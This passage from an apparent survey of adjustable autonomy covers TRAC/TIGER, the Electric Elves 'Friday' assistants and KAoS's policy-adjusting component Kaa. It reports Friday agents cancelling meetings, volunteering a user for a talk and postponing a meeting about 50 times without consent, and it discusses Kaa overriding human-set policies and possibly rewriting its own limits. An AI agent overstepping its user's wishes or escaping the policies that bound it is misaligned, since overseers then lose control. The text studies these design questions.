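Even this somewhat overstates the user's role. Suppose the truck's agent had ranked postponing the survey above abandoning it. With the same emergency, rule and supervisor, the agent would have driven to the town without asking anybody, because it would never have reached the plan that needs permission. So whether a handover happens depends on how the agent ranks its plans as well as on the supervisor's rule. Her preferences only partly determine that ranking.

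The programmers also influence what the agents do, because they decide which features a plan has. If they forget to tag a plan with Abandon, the rule about abandoning surveys won't apply to it. By 2002 they had also built fixed conditions into TIGER, which allowed it to interrupt one task for another only if the current task was not nearly finished, the new task had at least the same priority, and one of the supervisor's preferences favoured the switch. Myers and Morley intended to replace these conditions with rules like the supervisor's own, which would have made the system more user-based.

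The label fits rule changes best, since the supervisor can make them at any moment without waiting for an agent to ask. But a new rule affects only the agent's later choices, because the agent checks for permission when it selects a plan. A rule written at noon doesn't bring back a truck that left at eleven. To bring it back, the supervisor would presumably have to give the truck a new task.

### Limits, evaluation and later work

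TRAC leaves all control over autonomy to the supervisor, but Myers and Morley acknowledge that some situations might call for a more collaborative approach. An agent could start a dialogue when following the supervisor's guidance would interfere with its current goals, "rather than blindly following the user's recommendations". TRAC's agents don't do this. If the supervisor has told the trucks to stay off a certain road, and a truck can't reach its survey site by the deadline any other way, the truck has no way to propose an exception.

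The agent can at least report the trouble. TIGER's agents send the supervisor task results, news of emergencies and notices that they can't perform a task, as often and in as much detail as she chooses. She could read such a notice and change the rule herself, but she would have to connect the failed task to her rule, and the agent is in a better position to do that. More dialogue would mean more interruptions, though, for someone who already has too many vehicles to manage, so it isn't clearly an improvement in every case.

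The prototype was narrower than the framework in other ways. In 2001 Myers and Morley listed only permission requirements as supported by TIGER's vehicle agents, so consultation requirements were a design at that point. The prototype also lacked rules for a whole group, such as "Keep 2 trucks within 15 miles of headquarters". No truck can follow that rule alone, because each would have to know where the others are and agree with them on who stays. A supervisor can use guidance only to choose among plans that already exist, not to teach a truck a new way to cross a river. Myers and Morley saw the appeal of letting supervisors teach new behaviours, but worried that people would accidentally create incorrect or dangerous ones.

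Neither *Directing Agent Communities* nor *Resolving Conflicts in Agent Guidance* reports an experiment or a user study. Myers and Morley write that TIGER "already demonstrates the value of directability technology", but a working prototype shows only that agents can check such rules while they run. Testing whether a commander does better with the rules would require running the same simulated hurricane with and without them and comparing how many people get help in time.

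It would also be useful to know how many requests she receives. If 20 vehicles each asked for permission once every half hour, she would have to answer a request every 90 seconds on average, which is almost as much work as steering the vehicles herself. It would be just as useful to test whether people can write rules that do what they intend, since a rule about abandoning surveys can easily fail to cover a truck that only postpones one.

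TIGER ran on PRS, an agent system from the 1980s. The work continued with SPARK, a new belief-desire-intention system that *The SPARK Agent Framework* (Morley and Myers, 2004) introduced. SPARK gave its procedures a precise formal meaning so that software could check and repair them. It also included "advisability techniques" that let a user direct an agent, and its first reported use was as an office assistant for a manager.

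In *A Cognitive Framework for Delegation to an Assistive User Agent*, Myers and Yorke-Smith (2005) also designed an agent that performs tasks on a person's behalf, and they called the user's guidance and preferences "advice". In their framework, a user may delegate tasks that contradict each other or can't be done, so the agent needs a way to decide which goals to adopt and which of its commitments to revise. TRAC's agents didn't face that problem in the same form, because TRAC assumed that they had what they needed for every task they received.

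## When the agent starts the change: planning handovers in Electric Elves

The Electric Elves developers first used a simpler method to decide when an assistant should ask its user. After that method went wrong in their own office, they let each assistant calculate when to ask.

### Learning from the user's habits

The assistants, all named Friday, handled four kinds of decision: whether the user would get to a meeting on time, whether he was willing to fill an open role such as presenting at the research meeting, when to close the auction for such a role, and what to order for lunch. Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, usually with five to ten Fridays running at a time. This use began only after the builders had replaced their first method.

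That method was to learn from the user's choices, an approach Scerri and colleagues took from an earlier meeting scheduler called CAP. Whenever a decision came up, Friday recorded about a dozen facts about the situation and asked the user what he wanted. It also asked whether he wanted it to make such decisions by itself in future. A learning program called C4.5 turned his answers into two decision trees, each a series of questions about the recorded facts in which every answer leads to another question or to a verdict. The first tree chose an action, and the second determined whether Friday could take it without asking.

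Early tests were promising, but when the second tree sent a decision to the user, Friday waited indefinitely for his answer while his colleagues sat in the meeting room. The builders therefore had Friday act on its own if the user hadn't answered within five minutes. They ran this version around the clock, and it made some serious mistakes.

Tambe's agent, Friday, cancelled his meeting with the director of his division because it had generalised too far from its training examples. A decision tree learns which action is probably right, but it doesn't account for how much more harm some errors do than others, such as wrongly cancelling a meeting with a director compared with ordering the wrong sandwich.

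Pynadath's Friday cancelled the group's weekly research meeting. He hadn't answered within the time limit, so Friday had to make a decision it couldn't make well. A short postponement would have done less damage and given him longer to reply. The same is true of a third case, in which Tambe's Friday volunteered him for a presentation he didn't want to give. Friday had again generalized too far from a few examples, and the time limit had again run out.

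In the fourth mistake, one Friday delayed a meeting almost 50 times, by five minutes each time. Each delay was correct under the rule the agent had learned, but together they came to about four hours, and each one inconvenienced the other participants again. A single long postponement would have been much better, but Friday considered only the next step.

Scerri and colleagues think C4.5 might in theory have learned to avoid these problems with a very large amount of training data. That data would have been hard to collect, since nobody meets with a division director often enough to provide the examples.

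### Expected utility and uncertainty as reasons to ask

Other researchers had already proposed ways for a program to decide when to involve a person. One was to compare expected utilities. An action's expected utility is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability.

Horvitz, in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, describes LookOut, a program from Microsoft Research that examined each email its user opened. It estimated the probability that he would want to make an appointment or look at his calendar. LookOut then either did nothing, asked him, or went ahead and opened the calendar. Here are some made-up values for the six possible outcomes:

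| | He wants the calendar | He doesn't want it |
|---|---|---|
| Open it | 1 | 0 |
| Ask him | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Do nothing | 0.2 | 0.8 |

If p is the probability that the user wants the calendar, opening it has an expected utility of p, asking has 0.6 + 0.2p, and doing nothing has 0.8 − 0.6p. Doing nothing is best when p is below 0.25, asking between 0.25 and 0.75, and opening the calendar above 0.75. These thresholds depend on the situation. If the user is concentrating on other work, an unwanted calendar window does more harm, so LookOut needs a higher p before it opens one.

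*Attention-Sensitive Alerting* (Horvitz, Jacobs and Hovel, 2013; first published in 1999) added the loss caused by delay. Its method alerts the user to a new email only if the benefit of telling him now outweighs the harm of interrupting him. Suppose a message loses 0.1 points of value for every minute it goes unread, and he would check his inbox in 30 minutes anyway. Telling him now saves 3 points, which justifies an interruption that does 2 points of harm but not one that does 5, perhaps because he is in a meeting. The system has to estimate both the benefit and the harm. It judges the message's urgency from its text, and the user's attention from evidence such as his calendar, the sounds in his office and his use of the keyboard and mouse.

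A second proposal was for the agent to give up control to the user whenever its uncertainty was high, whatever the stakes. Scerri and colleagues attribute this rule to a 1999 paper by Gunderson and Martin on variable autonomy in maintenance robots. Gunderson and Martin also studied a simulated maintenance robot in *The effects of uncertainty on plan success* (2000).

This can send the wrong decisions to the user. Suppose Friday is 55% sure that its user wants turkey rather than ham, and 95% sure that he wants to cancel his meeting with the director. If Friday asks only when it is uncertain, it will ask about the sandwich and cancel the meeting without asking. But if the wrong sandwich does 1 point of harm and a wrong cancellation does 100, the expected harm of deciding alone is 0.45 for the sandwich and 5 for the meeting. Expected utility ranks the two decisions correctly, which may be why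 Electric Elves relied on it, as Kaa later did. The uncertainty rule has the advantage that nobody has to make up values for the harm.

### Why one handover isn't enough in a team

These methods make a single choice between acting and asking. If the program asks, the user has control until he answers. This works reasonably well for one person at a desk. Horvitz designed LookOut to wait a while for a reply, longer if the user seemed likely to want help, and then display an apology and disappear. Scerri and colleagues are therefore not quite right that LookOut did not address the possibility that the user fails to reply. LookOut could give up because nobody else was involved and the user could still open his calendar himself.

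Friday can't give up so easily. If eight people are waiting in a room for its user, every minute without a decision uses up eight minutes of other people's time. Friday often can't tell whether its user hasn't seen a message or is thinking about it.

Attention-Sensitive Alerting had already accounted for the harm caused by delay, so the main additions in Electric Elves were that delays affected a whole team and that the agent could plan what to do if the first handover failed.

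Scerri and colleagues call such a plan a transfer-of-control strategy. Friday carries out its steps in order until whoever has control makes the decision.

Each of these strategies is a string of letters. H gives control to the human user, A gives it to the agent, and D gains time, usually by postponing a meeting. H(5)A means "ask the user, wait up to five minutes, then decide", which is what the C4.5 version did whenever it asked. HDHA means "ask, postpone, ask again, then decide". The shortest strategies are the two one-shot choices, A (act at once) and H (ask and wait forever).

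### The value of a strategy

To compare strategies, the 2002 paper calculates an expected utility for each one:

EU = ∫₀^∞ P(t) × [Q(t) − W(t)] dt

P(t) is the probability density of the decision being made at time t, so the area under its curve between two times is the probability of a decision in that period. P(t) depends on who has control at the time. A user might take minutes or hours, while the paper assumes in its main examples that the agent can decide instantly.

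Q(t) is the expected quality of the decision the party in control would make at time t. It covers the chance of a mistake and the harm it would do, so it is low for an agent that is usually right but sometimes cancels the wrong meeting. Quality can change over time. For example, at nine o'clock Friday has little evidence of whether its user will be at a ten o'clock meeting, but by 9:55 it has more.

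W(t), the waiting cost, is the total harm to the team from having no decision until time t. The paper assumes that W(t) never decreases and that it stops growing at some deadline.

Finally, the integral adds up the results for all possible reply times, giving more weight to the likelier ones.

For a strategy with several steps, the integral breaks into pieces, one for each period of control. If the agent asks the user and takes control back at time T, the formula becomes:

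EU = ∫₀ᵀ P(t) × [Qᵤ(t) − W(t)] dt + (probability of no reply by T) × [Qₐ(T) − W(T)]

Qᵤ is the quality of the user's decision, and Qₐ is the quality of the agent's. The first part covers cases where the user replies in time, and the second covers the rest.

A postponement changes the waiting cost. Suppose that at time S the agent postpones the meeting, which gains V minutes at a price of C. The total cost of a decision at a later time t is then:

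W(S) + [W(t − V) − W(S − V)] + C

W(S) is the harm the team has already suffered, which the postponement doesn't undo. The bracketed term is the harm from the further wait, which now grows from an earlier and usually flatter point on the curve. C is the nuisance of the postponement itself.

### An example with numbers

Suppose the user's choice is worth 10 points and Friday's is worth 6. The user takes ten minutes to reply on average, and his reply times follow an exponential distribution, so his chance of replying in the next minute is the same however long Friday has already waited. Delaying the decision until minute t subtracts 0.02t² points, which is 0.5 points at minute 5, 2 at minute 10 and 8 at minute 20. We can ignore the deadline.

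If Friday decides at once, it gets 6 points. If it asks the user and waits without limit, the user's decision earns 10 points, but waiting subtracts an average of 4 (the average of t² is 200), so Friday also gets 6 on average.

With a ten-minute limit, there is a 63% chance that the user replies in time. Those cases contribute 6.32 points for decision quality minus 0.32 for waiting, or 6 points. In the other 37% of cases, Friday makes its own choice at minute 10, which is worth 6 points minus 2 for waiting. Weighted by probability, this adds 1.47 points, for a total of 7.47. The two one-shot choices are equally good, but asking with a limit is clearly better than either.

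Ten minutes is also the best limit here. Each extra minute of waiting gives Friday roughly a 10% chance of getting a choice 4 points better than its own, an expected gain of about 0.4 points. The penalty for waiting grows slowly at first and then faster. At minute 10, it is growing by exactly 0.4 points a minute, and after that each extra minute loses more than it gains.

The best limit depends on how quickly the user tends to reply. Scerri and colleagues report that Electric Elves users took five minutes on average to answer a question on their office computer, and an hour if it came through a handheld device. With everything else in the example unchanged, the results are:

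| Average reply time | Best limit | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 20 minutes | 9.02 |
| 10 minutes | 10 minutes | 7.47 |
| 60 minutes | 1 minute 40 seconds | 6.06 |

Friday should wait longest for the user who replies fastest, because another minute of waiting is worthwhile only if the user will probably answer in it. In the last row, asking gains so little over deciding at once that even a slight disruption to the user would make asking a mistake.

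The best limit also depends on the stakes. If Friday's own choice were worth −20 instead of 6, because it might cancel the wrong meeting, each extra minute would be worth about 3 points, and the best limit would be 75 minutes. No fixed limit is right for both cases.

Nobody will sit in a meeting room for 75 minutes, so postponing the meeting helps. With the original numbers, if the user still hasn't replied at minute 10, deciding then is worth 4 points (6 minus the 2 lost by waiting). Friday could instead postpone the meeting by ten minutes, which loses 0.5 points, and wait up to ten more minutes for a reply. The loss from waiting starts growing from zero again, so the new wait is worth 7.47, the same as the first. Subtracting the 0.5 and the 2 points already lost leaves an expected 4.97, about 1 point more than deciding. This situation comes up 37% of the time, so the option to postpone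 raises the value of the whole strategy from 7.47 to 7.83.

This calculation follows the paper's formula, which still counts the harm from the first ten minutes of waiting. If the postponement undid that harm too, the strategy would be worth 8.56. The right figure depends on the kind of harm. Postponement can't return ten minutes that people have wasted in a meeting room, but it does give a presenter back lost preparation time.

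At minute 20 Friday faces the same choice again. If every postponement carries the same penalty, each is as attractive as the first, and the formula can reproduce the failure of the C4.5 version. But people get more annoyed each time, and in our example Friday should stop when the penalty for the next postponement would exceed 1.47. Scerri and colleagues show that, for any number of postponements, there is some situation in which exactly that number is best. For meetings they nevertheless allowed at most three, by giving the fourth an infinite penalty.

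Postponing is most useful when the user has a moderate chance of replying. A user who almost never replies won't do so in the extra time either, and one who replies almost immediately doesn't need it.

### How much depends on the waiting cost

The case for taking control back assumes that the penalty for each minute of waiting grows over time. Suppose instead that each minute loses the same number of points, c, while an extra minute of waiting still gains about 0.4 points. If c is less than 0.4, every further minute gains more than it loses, so Friday should wait forever. If c is more than 0.4, even the first minute loses more than it gains, so Friday shouldn't ask at all.

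The formula gives the same answer. With a limit of T minutes and a linear cost, the expected utility is:

EU = 6 + (4 − 10c) × (1 − e^(−T/10))

The last factor rises steadily from zero towards one as T grows. If 4 − 10c is positive, a longer limit is always better, and if it is negative, a shorter one is. (If c is 0.4, the limit makes no difference.) The best limit is therefore zero or infinite, both of which are one-shot choices. The 2002 paper points out more generally that if the waiting cost doesn't accelerate and the user's chance of replying stays constant, an agent that has handed over control should never take it back.

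The assumption that each minute of delay does more harm than the last is probably realistic for meetings. Few people mind waiting two minutes, but after 20 minutes they start to leave, and then the meeting is lost. The assumption seems less realistic for a task where each minute of delay wastes one more minute of somebody's time.

The other half of the assumption is also doubtful, though here the doubt favours taking control back. A user who hasn't answered for half an hour has probably not seen the message, so a reply in the next minute is less likely than it was at the start. A time limit can then make sense even if the harm from delay grows at a constant rate, because the expected benefit of waiting falls over time.

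### A plan for every situation

The formula evaluates one strategy at a time, but a user may leave his office while Friday is waiting for him, which changes how quickly he is likely to reply. The builders therefore used a Markov decision process, a standard mathematical model for a series of decisions whose results depend partly on chance. For each meeting, it has four parts:

- The states describe the situations Friday might be in. A state records who has control, whether the user has replied, how long it is until the meeting, the time for which people originally scheduled it, whether it is still on, and where the user is. There are 2,800 states for a single meeting, mostly because the model divides time very finely.
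- The actions are to ask the user, wait, postpone the meeting by various amounts, cancel it, or announce that the user will or won't attend.
- The transition probabilities give the chance of moving from one state to another after each action. For example, the user may reply in the next few minutes, or walk from his office to the meeting room.
- The rewards are points for good and bad results. Friday gains points if the meeting takes place, and more if its user is there. It loses points for departing from the original schedule, for keeping people waiting and for sending its user a message, which costs more on a phone than on his office computer.

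The solution is a plan that gives the best action in every state. Friday finds it by value iteration, which starts with a rough value for each state and repeatedly improves it. In each round, the new value of a state is the best result that any action can achieve, counting the immediate reward and the values of the states that might follow.

In our earlier example, suppose it is minute 9 and the user hasn't replied. Deciding now is worth 6 points, leaving aside those already lost to waiting. If Friday waits one more minute, it has a 9.5% chance of getting the user's 10 points and a 90.5% chance of getting its own 6, for an average of 6.38. The extra minute subtracts 0.38, so waiting is better, but by less than a thousandth of a point. At minute 10, waiting another minute would subtract 0.42, so Friday should decide. Repeating such comparisons for every state produces the ten-minute limit,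 or something very close to it, without anyone having to write the strategy in advance.

The plan in effect contains many strategies, and what the user does determines which one Friday follows. For example, because the user's location is part of the state, Friday might first wait for him to answer from his office computer, then postpone the meeting as soon as he leaves the building.

The users didn't have to accept the whole plan, since they could impose safety constraints on it.

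### What happened in daily use

The Fridays monitored nearly 700 meetings in seven months. Some users had fewer than 20 and others more than 250. For most users, about half of the meetings were delayed, including regular meetings cancelled for reasons such as travel. Friday made at least half of these changes by itself for most users, and the users made the rest. So although Maheswaran and colleagues call this system "agent-based", users often took the initiative themselves.

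Scerri and colleagues report that the new version never repeated any of the four mistakes, as one would expect from its design. A mistaken cancellation now carries a large penalty, so Friday asks before it cancels. Each postponement also carries a penalty, so one long postponement is better than many short ones. The remaining mistakes were usually small, such as asking a few minutes too early. The group also now sent very few emails about late meetings, because the Fridays passed on the news.

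Friday had drawbacks. It posted its user's location on a web page, which saved people from having to look for him but left users feeling that they had less privacy. Users also had to adjust to the agent, and some began to arrive a minute or two early in case their Friday classed them as late and postponed the meeting.

The evidence is encouraging but limited. The users belonged to the research team that built the system, and there was no control group. The published figures show how often Friday postponed a meeting, but not how often its user would have agreed. The researchers acknowledge that users' feedback is too subjective to establish whether Friday's decisions were the best possible.

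They also used their formula to calculate the value of several strategies in different situations. The small meetings in this table are ones in which the user takes an active part, while he only listens in the large ones:

| Meeting and user's location | Decide at once | Ask and wait without limit | Ask, then decide | Ask, postpone, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small, user in his office | 14.8 | −277 | 41.9 | 42.05 |
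| Small, user at the meeting place | 14.8 | −2 × 10⁵ | 39.2 | 39.1 |
| Small, user away from the department | 14.8 | −6 × 10⁷ | 31.4 | 28.0 |
| Large, user in his office | 14.6 | −7 × 10¹² | 30.74 | 30.65 |
| Large, user at the meeting place | 14.5 | −7 × 10¹⁴ | 25.1 | 23.5 |
| Large, user away from the department | 14.6 | −2 × 10¹⁷ | 14.6 | 7.7 |

Asking and then deciding is the best or nearly the best choice in every row, although in the last row it is no better than deciding at once. The large negative numbers come from the assumption that the harm from waiting grows exponentially. No meeting can do that much harm, so the table greatly exaggerates how bad it is to wait without limit. A sensible deadline would bring those numbers much closer to zero, but waiting forever for someone who isn't coming would still be a bad choice.

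Scerri and colleagues found that Friday's actual plans matched these predictions almost exactly, if one ignores any postponements at the start. That is a rather large exception, because in four of the six situations Friday postponed the meeting twice before asking anyone anything. They explain that Friday was delaying to reduce its uncertainty, which the simpler formula doesn't account for. This is plausible, but it means the formula predicted only the later part of what Friday did.

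The builders also tested how the plan changes when its numbers change. Friday asks the user most often when the penalty for a postponement is moderate, because a mistaken postponement does little harm if the penalty is very small, and postponing is clearly wrong if the penalty is very large. Small errors in the numbers had little effect near the values the builders had chosen, but some small errors elsewhere altered the plan a lot.

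To see whether longer strategies were useful outside their own office, the researchers generated random groups of 3 to 25 possible decision-makers. The best strategy involved more than one transfer of control in 70% of cases. When the harm from waiting grew very slowly, it was usually best to hand the decision to the most capable party and leave it there. When it grew quickly, the agent did best to ask briefly and then decide. Longer sequences were useful mainly at rates in between. This test also assumed that the harm from waiting grew exponentially and that the chance of a reply stayed constant, so the 70% figure may not apply to other kinds of work.

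Elaborate planning proved unnecessary for the research presentation auctions. The agent picked the presenter in five of seven auctions, and a person picked in the other two because of unusual circumstances such as a visitor. The meetings and the pattern of bids hardly varied from week to week, so the builders replaced the decision process with three lines of code that followed one fixed strategy. They tested both versions on the records of three past auctions. The original closed them with 25%, 14% and 29% of the available time left, and the replacement with 26%, 20% and 23%. Scerri and colleagues accept that C4.5 might have worked well enough for a decision like this one.

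### When Friday is wrong about its user

The model treats each decision as if it were the only one. If Friday asks its user five questions at once, he will probably take longer to answer each of them, but the calculation for one question leaves out the other four. It also leaves out what the other Fridays are about to do. If one of them is going to postpone a meeting anyway, the rest have no reason to ask their users about it. The model also assumes that a user's reply is correct, so if he says he will be there in 15 minutes, Friday plans for him to arrive then.

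The builders went on to address a weakness in Friday's information about its user's location. An ordinary Markov decision process assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in. But Friday could only infer where its user was, and it could be wrong. The user might have left his GPS receiver in his car, or be reading a printed paper at his desk.

The earlier example shows that a good plan for the wrong state can be much worse than no plan. Suppose Friday concludes that its user is at his computer, where he replies in five minutes on average, so it sets a limit of 20 minutes. In fact he has gone out, and the question will reach him only on his handheld device, where he takes an hour. Friday will probably wait the full 20 minutes without getting a reply, and the expected utility falls to 0.71, compared with 6 if it had never asked.

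Tambe and some of his colleagues later turned to partially observable Markov decision processes, in which the agent keeps a probability for each possible state, instead of assuming that it knows the state, and updates these probabilities when new evidence arrives. Suppose Friday estimates a 70% chance that its user is in the building. The GPS then reads "away", which it does 90% of the time when he is away but also 20% of the time when he is inside. The probability that he is away rises from 30% to 66%. An agent that takes the remaining 34% into account can determine that it is worth asking him first, whereas one that treated the reading as certain might announce that he isn't coming and would be wrong about a third of the time.

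But these models are much harder to solve. A plan needs an action for each of the infinitely many combinations of probabilities that the agent might assign to the 2,800 states, rather than just one action per state. An assistant has to find a plan before the meeting starts, so in practice it needs methods that simplify the problem or approximate the answer.

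## When a third party starts the change: KAoS and its adjusting component

Friday can act while its user is away, but it can't lift a safety constraint he has set. Suppose he has forbidden it to move the weekly meeting, and a burst pipe closes the building on the morning of the meeting. Friday has to leave the meeting where it is until he changes the rule. Kaa, the adjusting component of KAoS, is meant for situations like this, where a rule no longer makes sense and nobody is there to change it.

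### How people write a policy

KAoS has two kinds of authorization and two kinds of obligation:

| Kind of policy | Effect | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Positive authorization | Allows an action | Robots may enter the staging area. |
| Negative authorization | Forbids an action | Robots may not enter the staging area. |
| Positive obligation | Requires an action | Robots must beep before they move. |
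| Negative obligation | Waives a requirement | Robots need not beep before they move. |

A negative obligation is easy to confuse with a ban, or negative authorization. A robot under a negative obligation may still beep if its program makes it, but a negative authorization would require it to keep quiet.

*An Ontology-Based Representation for Policy-Governed Adjustable Autonomy* (Jung, Bradshaw and colleagues, 2004) describes how people write policies by choosing from menus. The user first picks an actor, such as a certain robot or all robots, and the program lists the actions that actor can perform. When the user picks an action, the program shows its properties, such as the destination of a message, with the valid values for each. Each value the user fills in narrows the policy. An obligation also needs a trigger, an event or state that makes the required action due. In the beeping policy,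 the trigger is an attempt to move.

These menus prevent nonsensical rules, but an author can still write a rule that doesn't cover the case they had in mind.

A rule written in general terms can cover more robots and allow more ways to comply. In *A Semantically Rich Policy Based Approach to Robot Control*, Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues compare an order for one robot to beep before it moves with an order for all robots to warn before they move. The second order also covers robots that join the team later, and each robot can warn in its own way, by beeping or by flashing its lights. KAoS can apply this order because its ontology, a structured vocabulary, defines both beeping and flashing lights as kinds of warning.

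The same paper, from 2006, describes a demonstration for NASA in which several policies worked together. An astronaut on a simulated Mars walk asked a robot to take his picture. The robot was too far away, and a policy forbade it to move because of an earlier task, so it could not take the picture. This failure triggered two obligations. The robot had to notify the astronaut and, after checking that he agreed, try to pass the job to another robot that could do it. Before the second robot moved to take the picture, a third obligation made it beep. The robots' own programs only had to cover moving, beeping and taking pictures.

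Policies can conflict. For example, one might let an agent send messages to everyone in a group while another forbids it to contact a certain member. KAoS checks for such conflicts when somebody adds or changes a policy. The policy with the higher priority number or the more recent date takes precedence. If that doesn't settle the conflict, KAoS asks the administrator, who can delete one of the policies, change the priorities or have the program narrow one policy until the two no longer overlap.

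Policies can combine badly without conflicting. If one policy forbids the members of a group to talk to each other and another forbids them to talk to outsiders, nobody in the group can talk to anyone. In 2004 KAoS could not yet flag such cases.

### Why the KAoS group added Kaa

Policies reflect what people expected when they wrote them. Jung and colleagues describe the aim of adjustable autonomy as a balance between the convenience of delegating everything and the comfort of keeping back whatever the system can't be trusted with. A fixed set of policies that strikes this balance at first can lose it within hours if a sensor fails or the weather changes.

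A suitable person, if there is one, can then change the policies. In *Policy-Based Coordination in Joint Human-Agent Activity*, Bradshaw, Feltovich and colleagues (2004) expect Kaa to help when the existing policies have led, or will probably lead, to failure or poor performance, and no one both competent and authorized is available to decide. Competence and authority may belong to different people. For example, an astronaut standing beside a stuck robot may be able to see that its path is clear but have no authority over its policies, while the mission commander has the authority but is out of radio contact.

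Writing better policies would be simpler than relying on Kaa. A robot with a broken beeper can still obey the general order to warn if its lights work. Policies can also contain their own exceptions, such as a ban on entering an area except in an emergency. Each exception written in advance leaves Kaa one less case to handle, and the supervisor can read it beforehand. Kaa is therefore most useful where nobody foresaw the problem, or where the right answer depends on weighing several things that vary from case to case.

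### The robot with the broken beeper

Bradshaw, Jung and colleagues (2004), in *Toward Trustworthy Adjustable Autonomy in KAoS*, set out how Kaa adjusts an agent's autonomy. Suppose a robot has to carry a part down a corridor, its policy specifically requires a beep before it moves, and its beeper fails. Kaa's work then goes through these steps:

1. An event triggers it. Here, the robot tries to beep and nothing happens, so it can't move without violating its obligation.
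2. Kaa receives a description of the failed action, including which robot attempted it and in what circumstances.
3. Kaa puts this information into an influence diagram, which represents the decision.
4. It compares the expected utility of each possible change with that of the status quo, in which the policy stays as it is.
5. If a change is better than the status quo, Kaa makes it. For example, it might waive the obligation to beep.
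6. Later, Kaa reverses the change. A waiver can cover a single event or a fixed time, so the robot doesn't stay silent for good.

An influence diagram is a graph of a decision whose result depends partly on chance. It has three kinds of node. A decision node lists the options, a chance node gives the probabilities of events nobody controls, and a value node gives the value of each result. Arrows show which nodes affect which. In the corridor, the decision is how to proceed, the main chance node is whether somebody is in the way, and the value depends on both.

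The following numbers are invented. Delivering the part by moving silently is worth 10 points. Striking a bystander costs 200, and standing still is worth 0. If p is the chance of striking somebody, moving silently has an expected utility of

10 − 200p

This is zero when p is 0.05, so the robot should move silently if the chance of a strike is below 5 percent and otherwise stay where it is.

Kaa has to estimate p from the available evidence. Suppose somebody is in the robot's path 10 percent of the time, and the robot would hit anyone it hadn't warned. Moving silently is then worth −10, and Kaa should leave the policy unchanged. But the robot also has a camera, which reports a clear path 95 percent of the time when the path is clear and 20 percent of the time when somebody is there. If the camera reports a clear path, the chance that somebody is there falls to about 2.3 percent, and moving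 silently is worth 5.4.

Waiving the obligation isn't the only possible change. Kaa can also look for extra capabilities, so it could ask another robot to come over and beep. Suppose that the delay lowers the value of the delivery to 7, and that a beep gets four out of five people out of the way. The expected utility of this option is 7 − 40p, and the results are:

| Chance that somebody is in the path | Move silently | Have another robot beep | Stand still |
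|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 8 | 6.6 | 0 |
| 2.3% | 5.4 | 6.1 | 0 |
| 5% | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| 20% | −30 | −1 | 0 |

With the other robot available, moving silently is best only if the chance is below about 1.9 percent, and standing still is best only if it is above 17.5 percent. A version of Kaa that could change only permissions and obligations would miss the best option whenever the chance fell between those values. This is the practical argument for the KAoS group's long list of adjustments.

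The calculation resembles LookOut's more than Friday's. Kaa picks the best single change for the present situation and doesn't plan what to do if that change fails. If the second robot never arrives, Kaa has to start again with a new event.

### Who gets the first try

A policy can also prescribe who deals with a problem, and in what order. There are four possibilities:

- Kaa decides alone.
- A person decides alone.
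- A person gets the first try, and Kaa decides if he doesn't.
- Kaa gets the first try, and a person decides if Kaa can't solve the problem.

Two problems from the group's work for the US Navy show why no single order suits every situation. One person managed four robots searching for a clear lane for landing craft to approach a beach. If the robots lost communications, the network software could move one of them to act as a relay. But a robot that suddenly left its search might alarm the supervisor or delay the mission, so a policy blocked such moves until the supervisor approved them.

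If only a person can decide this case, the robots may get stuck. The broken link may be the one to the supervisor, so the request for approval can't reach him and the robot that could restore the link keeps waiting. Friday's first version got stuck in the same way. If Kaa decides alone, the link comes back quickly, but the supervisor may see a robot drive off without knowing why. Asking him first and letting Kaa decide after a short wait avoids both problems. In the notation of Electric Elves, this is H(5)A with Kaa in place of the agent, except that a policy fixes the order in advance, whereas Friday would have calculated it.

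The other problem arises when a robot finds an object that might be a mine. In the demonstration that Johnson and colleagues describe, a robot that couldn't classify an object well enough had to get help. A person is probably the better judge of a blurred picture. Mistaking a rock for a mine makes the search longer, but missing a mine could sink a landing craft, so it would be reckless to let Kaa declare the object harmless just because the supervisor hadn't answered within five minutes.

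Kaa could still go first in a smaller role, by sending a second robot with a better camera and calling the supervisor only if the object remained doubtful. The supervisor, who has four robots to manage, would get fewer questions and still make every difficult classification himself. So the same mission can reasonably use one order for relays and another for mines.

Putting a person first isn't always the cautious choice. Schurr, Marecki and Tambe (2008), in *RIAACT*, report that human advice sometimes made a team of agents perform worse in simulations of disaster response. The person had an overview of the problem but couldn't get accurate local information about each agent in time. The same problem may arise with the relay robot, because it can measure signal strength where it stands and the supervisor can't. This seems less of a worry with the mine, as long as the supervisor receives the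 picture.

### What the demonstrations involved

The 2004 paper on Kaa reports demonstrations rather than measured results. They show that the component can run and change policies while robots are working, but not how often it chose correctly or whether a team with Kaa finds a clear lane faster than a team without it. That year, Jung and colleagues still hoped to complete a formal model of how Kaa's reasoning would lead to effective adjustments.

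Johnson and colleagues describe two later uses of Kaa, in a project on security robots for transport. In the first, a fire broke out in an area that the operator had closed to robots. Kaa detected the emergency and overrode the ban once, for the robots that could help. In the second, people had prepared a set of policies for each US government threat level, and Kaa switched between the sets as the level changed from green to yellow to red.

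Neither use tests Kaa's judgement very much. Almost everybody would let a robot into a closed area to fight a fire, and a policy with an exception for emergencies would have had nearly the same effect if there were some way to detect the fire. People had also already decided what each threat level should mean. The beeper problem is harder because a careful person might decide it either way. Johnson and colleagues report that checking an action against the policies takes around ten milliseconds. They give no other performance figures, and say their next step is to measure the benefits quantitatively.

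### Who limits Kaa

A component that can rewrite the rules could in principle remove every limit people have set, so the KAoS group makes Kaa itself subject to policy. KAoS treats adding, changing or removing a policy as an action, like moving or sending a message. Jung and colleagues point out that the system can therefore reason about policy changes without a special mechanism for "metapolicy", or policy about policies. For example, a supervisor could write a policy that allows Kaa to waive the obligation to beep but not to lift the ban on the staging area.

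This is a good answer to the worry that Kaa might take over, provided that only people can change the policies about Kaa. If Kaa may change any policy, it may also change the ones that limit it, and those limits then give little protection.

The answer is weaker against the worry that Kaa might use its powers badly. A policy that lets Kaa waive the beep lets it do so in a crowded corridor as well as an empty one. The supervisor could add a condition, such as no people within ten metres, but each such condition moves part of the decision from Kaa back to the person who writes the rules, who failed to foresee the problem in the first place. Broader bounds let Kaa help in more unexpected situations, but they also let it make more mistakes that nobody expected. TRAC's supervisor faced much the same choice when she decided how broadly to word a permission requirement.

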